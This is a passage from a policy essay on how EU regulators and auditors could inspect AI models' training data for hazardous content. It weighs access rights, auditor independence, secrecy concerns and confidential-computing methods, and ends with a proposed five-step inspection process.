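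The rules for these evaluations took effect in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Training data isn't on the list, but the regulation also allows access to extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach, and at most companies at least some employees would be able to reach the data. The text doesn't settle whether the Commission can demand it. A provider could object that Article 92 is about access to the model and that the data isn't part of the model. The Commission could answer that it can't investigate a risk from what a model learned without seeing the data it learned from.

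Even on the narrow reading, experts could probably read the filter's code and test the model thoroughly, including by fine-tuning it, but they might not be able to sample the documents. The Commission's stated policy of not checking whether "specific content has been used" concerns the public summary, so it wouldn't obviously prevent a search of the documents in a systemic-risk investigation. It does suggest that the office isn't eager to conduct one.

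Outside auditors could do the same technical work, and might do it better than government agencies. Shen and colleagues doubt that agencies have enough AI specialists to verify disclosures. But auditors have no right of access. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) notes that developers generally let outside evaluators query a model but not inspect its weights or training data. An auditor working under contract sees only what the contract allows, and may be less critical in the hope of being hired again.

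Auditors appointed by the Commission would have legal backing. Before choosing an expert, the Commission has to consider whether the expert and the provider share ownership or management, and whether they have had any contracts with each other over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could shrink an already small pool of experts, since many people who understand training data at this scale have worked for the companies that produce it.

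### Would inspection give away secrets?

Developers have reason to resist detailed disclosure, both because it could expose trade secrets and because a list of what a weapons filter removed would help attackers find the material.

Both are good reasons not to publish the details. They even count against a public service that only answers yes or no to whether a document was in the training data. A rival could submit millions of documents and reconstruct much of the dataset. Someone looking for dangerous papers could submit every article from a virology journal and note which ones were missing. If the developer had included nearly all of the journal, the gaps would point to the papers its filter rated most hazardous.

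The usual reply is that an inspector can examine the data in confidence and publish only the conclusion. Harack argues that software can do this more safely than people, because a program keeps only what it is written to keep. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated the idea with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The parties inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without showing each other that data.

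This arrangement protects the inspector's secrets too. A good test for weapons material contains some weapons knowledge, so the inspector won't want to hand it over. A developer that knew which documents the inspector would look for could also remove those and leave the rest. The Commission's new rules address part of this problem by letting the Commission order a provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access to a model.

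Harack considers today's confidential computing good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it to keep state secrets from a government as capable as the United States' or China's. For those secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes taking random samples from records the developer has already committed to and examining them on machines with no outside connection. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback, if and when they mature.

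Confidential inspection therefore answers most of the secrecy objection. But Harack goes too far in suggesting that developers could use it to show that their training data "does not contain dangerous knowledge". They could show only that a particular program had searched the data and found nothing.

A realistic inspection might combine several of the methods above:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its data, and adds another whenever it adds a dataset.
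2. Recording software and random replays tie the finished model to those fingerprints.
3. Inspectors run their own classifier, and a confidential list of known hazardous documents, over the data in a sealed environment.
4. Vetted specialists read the documents it flags, plus a random sample of those it passes, with extra samples from biology and chemistry.
5. The inspectors publish their definition in general terms and an upper limit on what remains.

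Most of these steps use existing techniques, although the second has worked only on models far smaller than today's leading ones. The public would have to trust the inspectors instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the developer neither chose nor paid them. The published limit might still be hundreds of documents in biology and chemistry and tens of thousands elsewhere, and it might not cover a small dataset secretly added to a few training updates.
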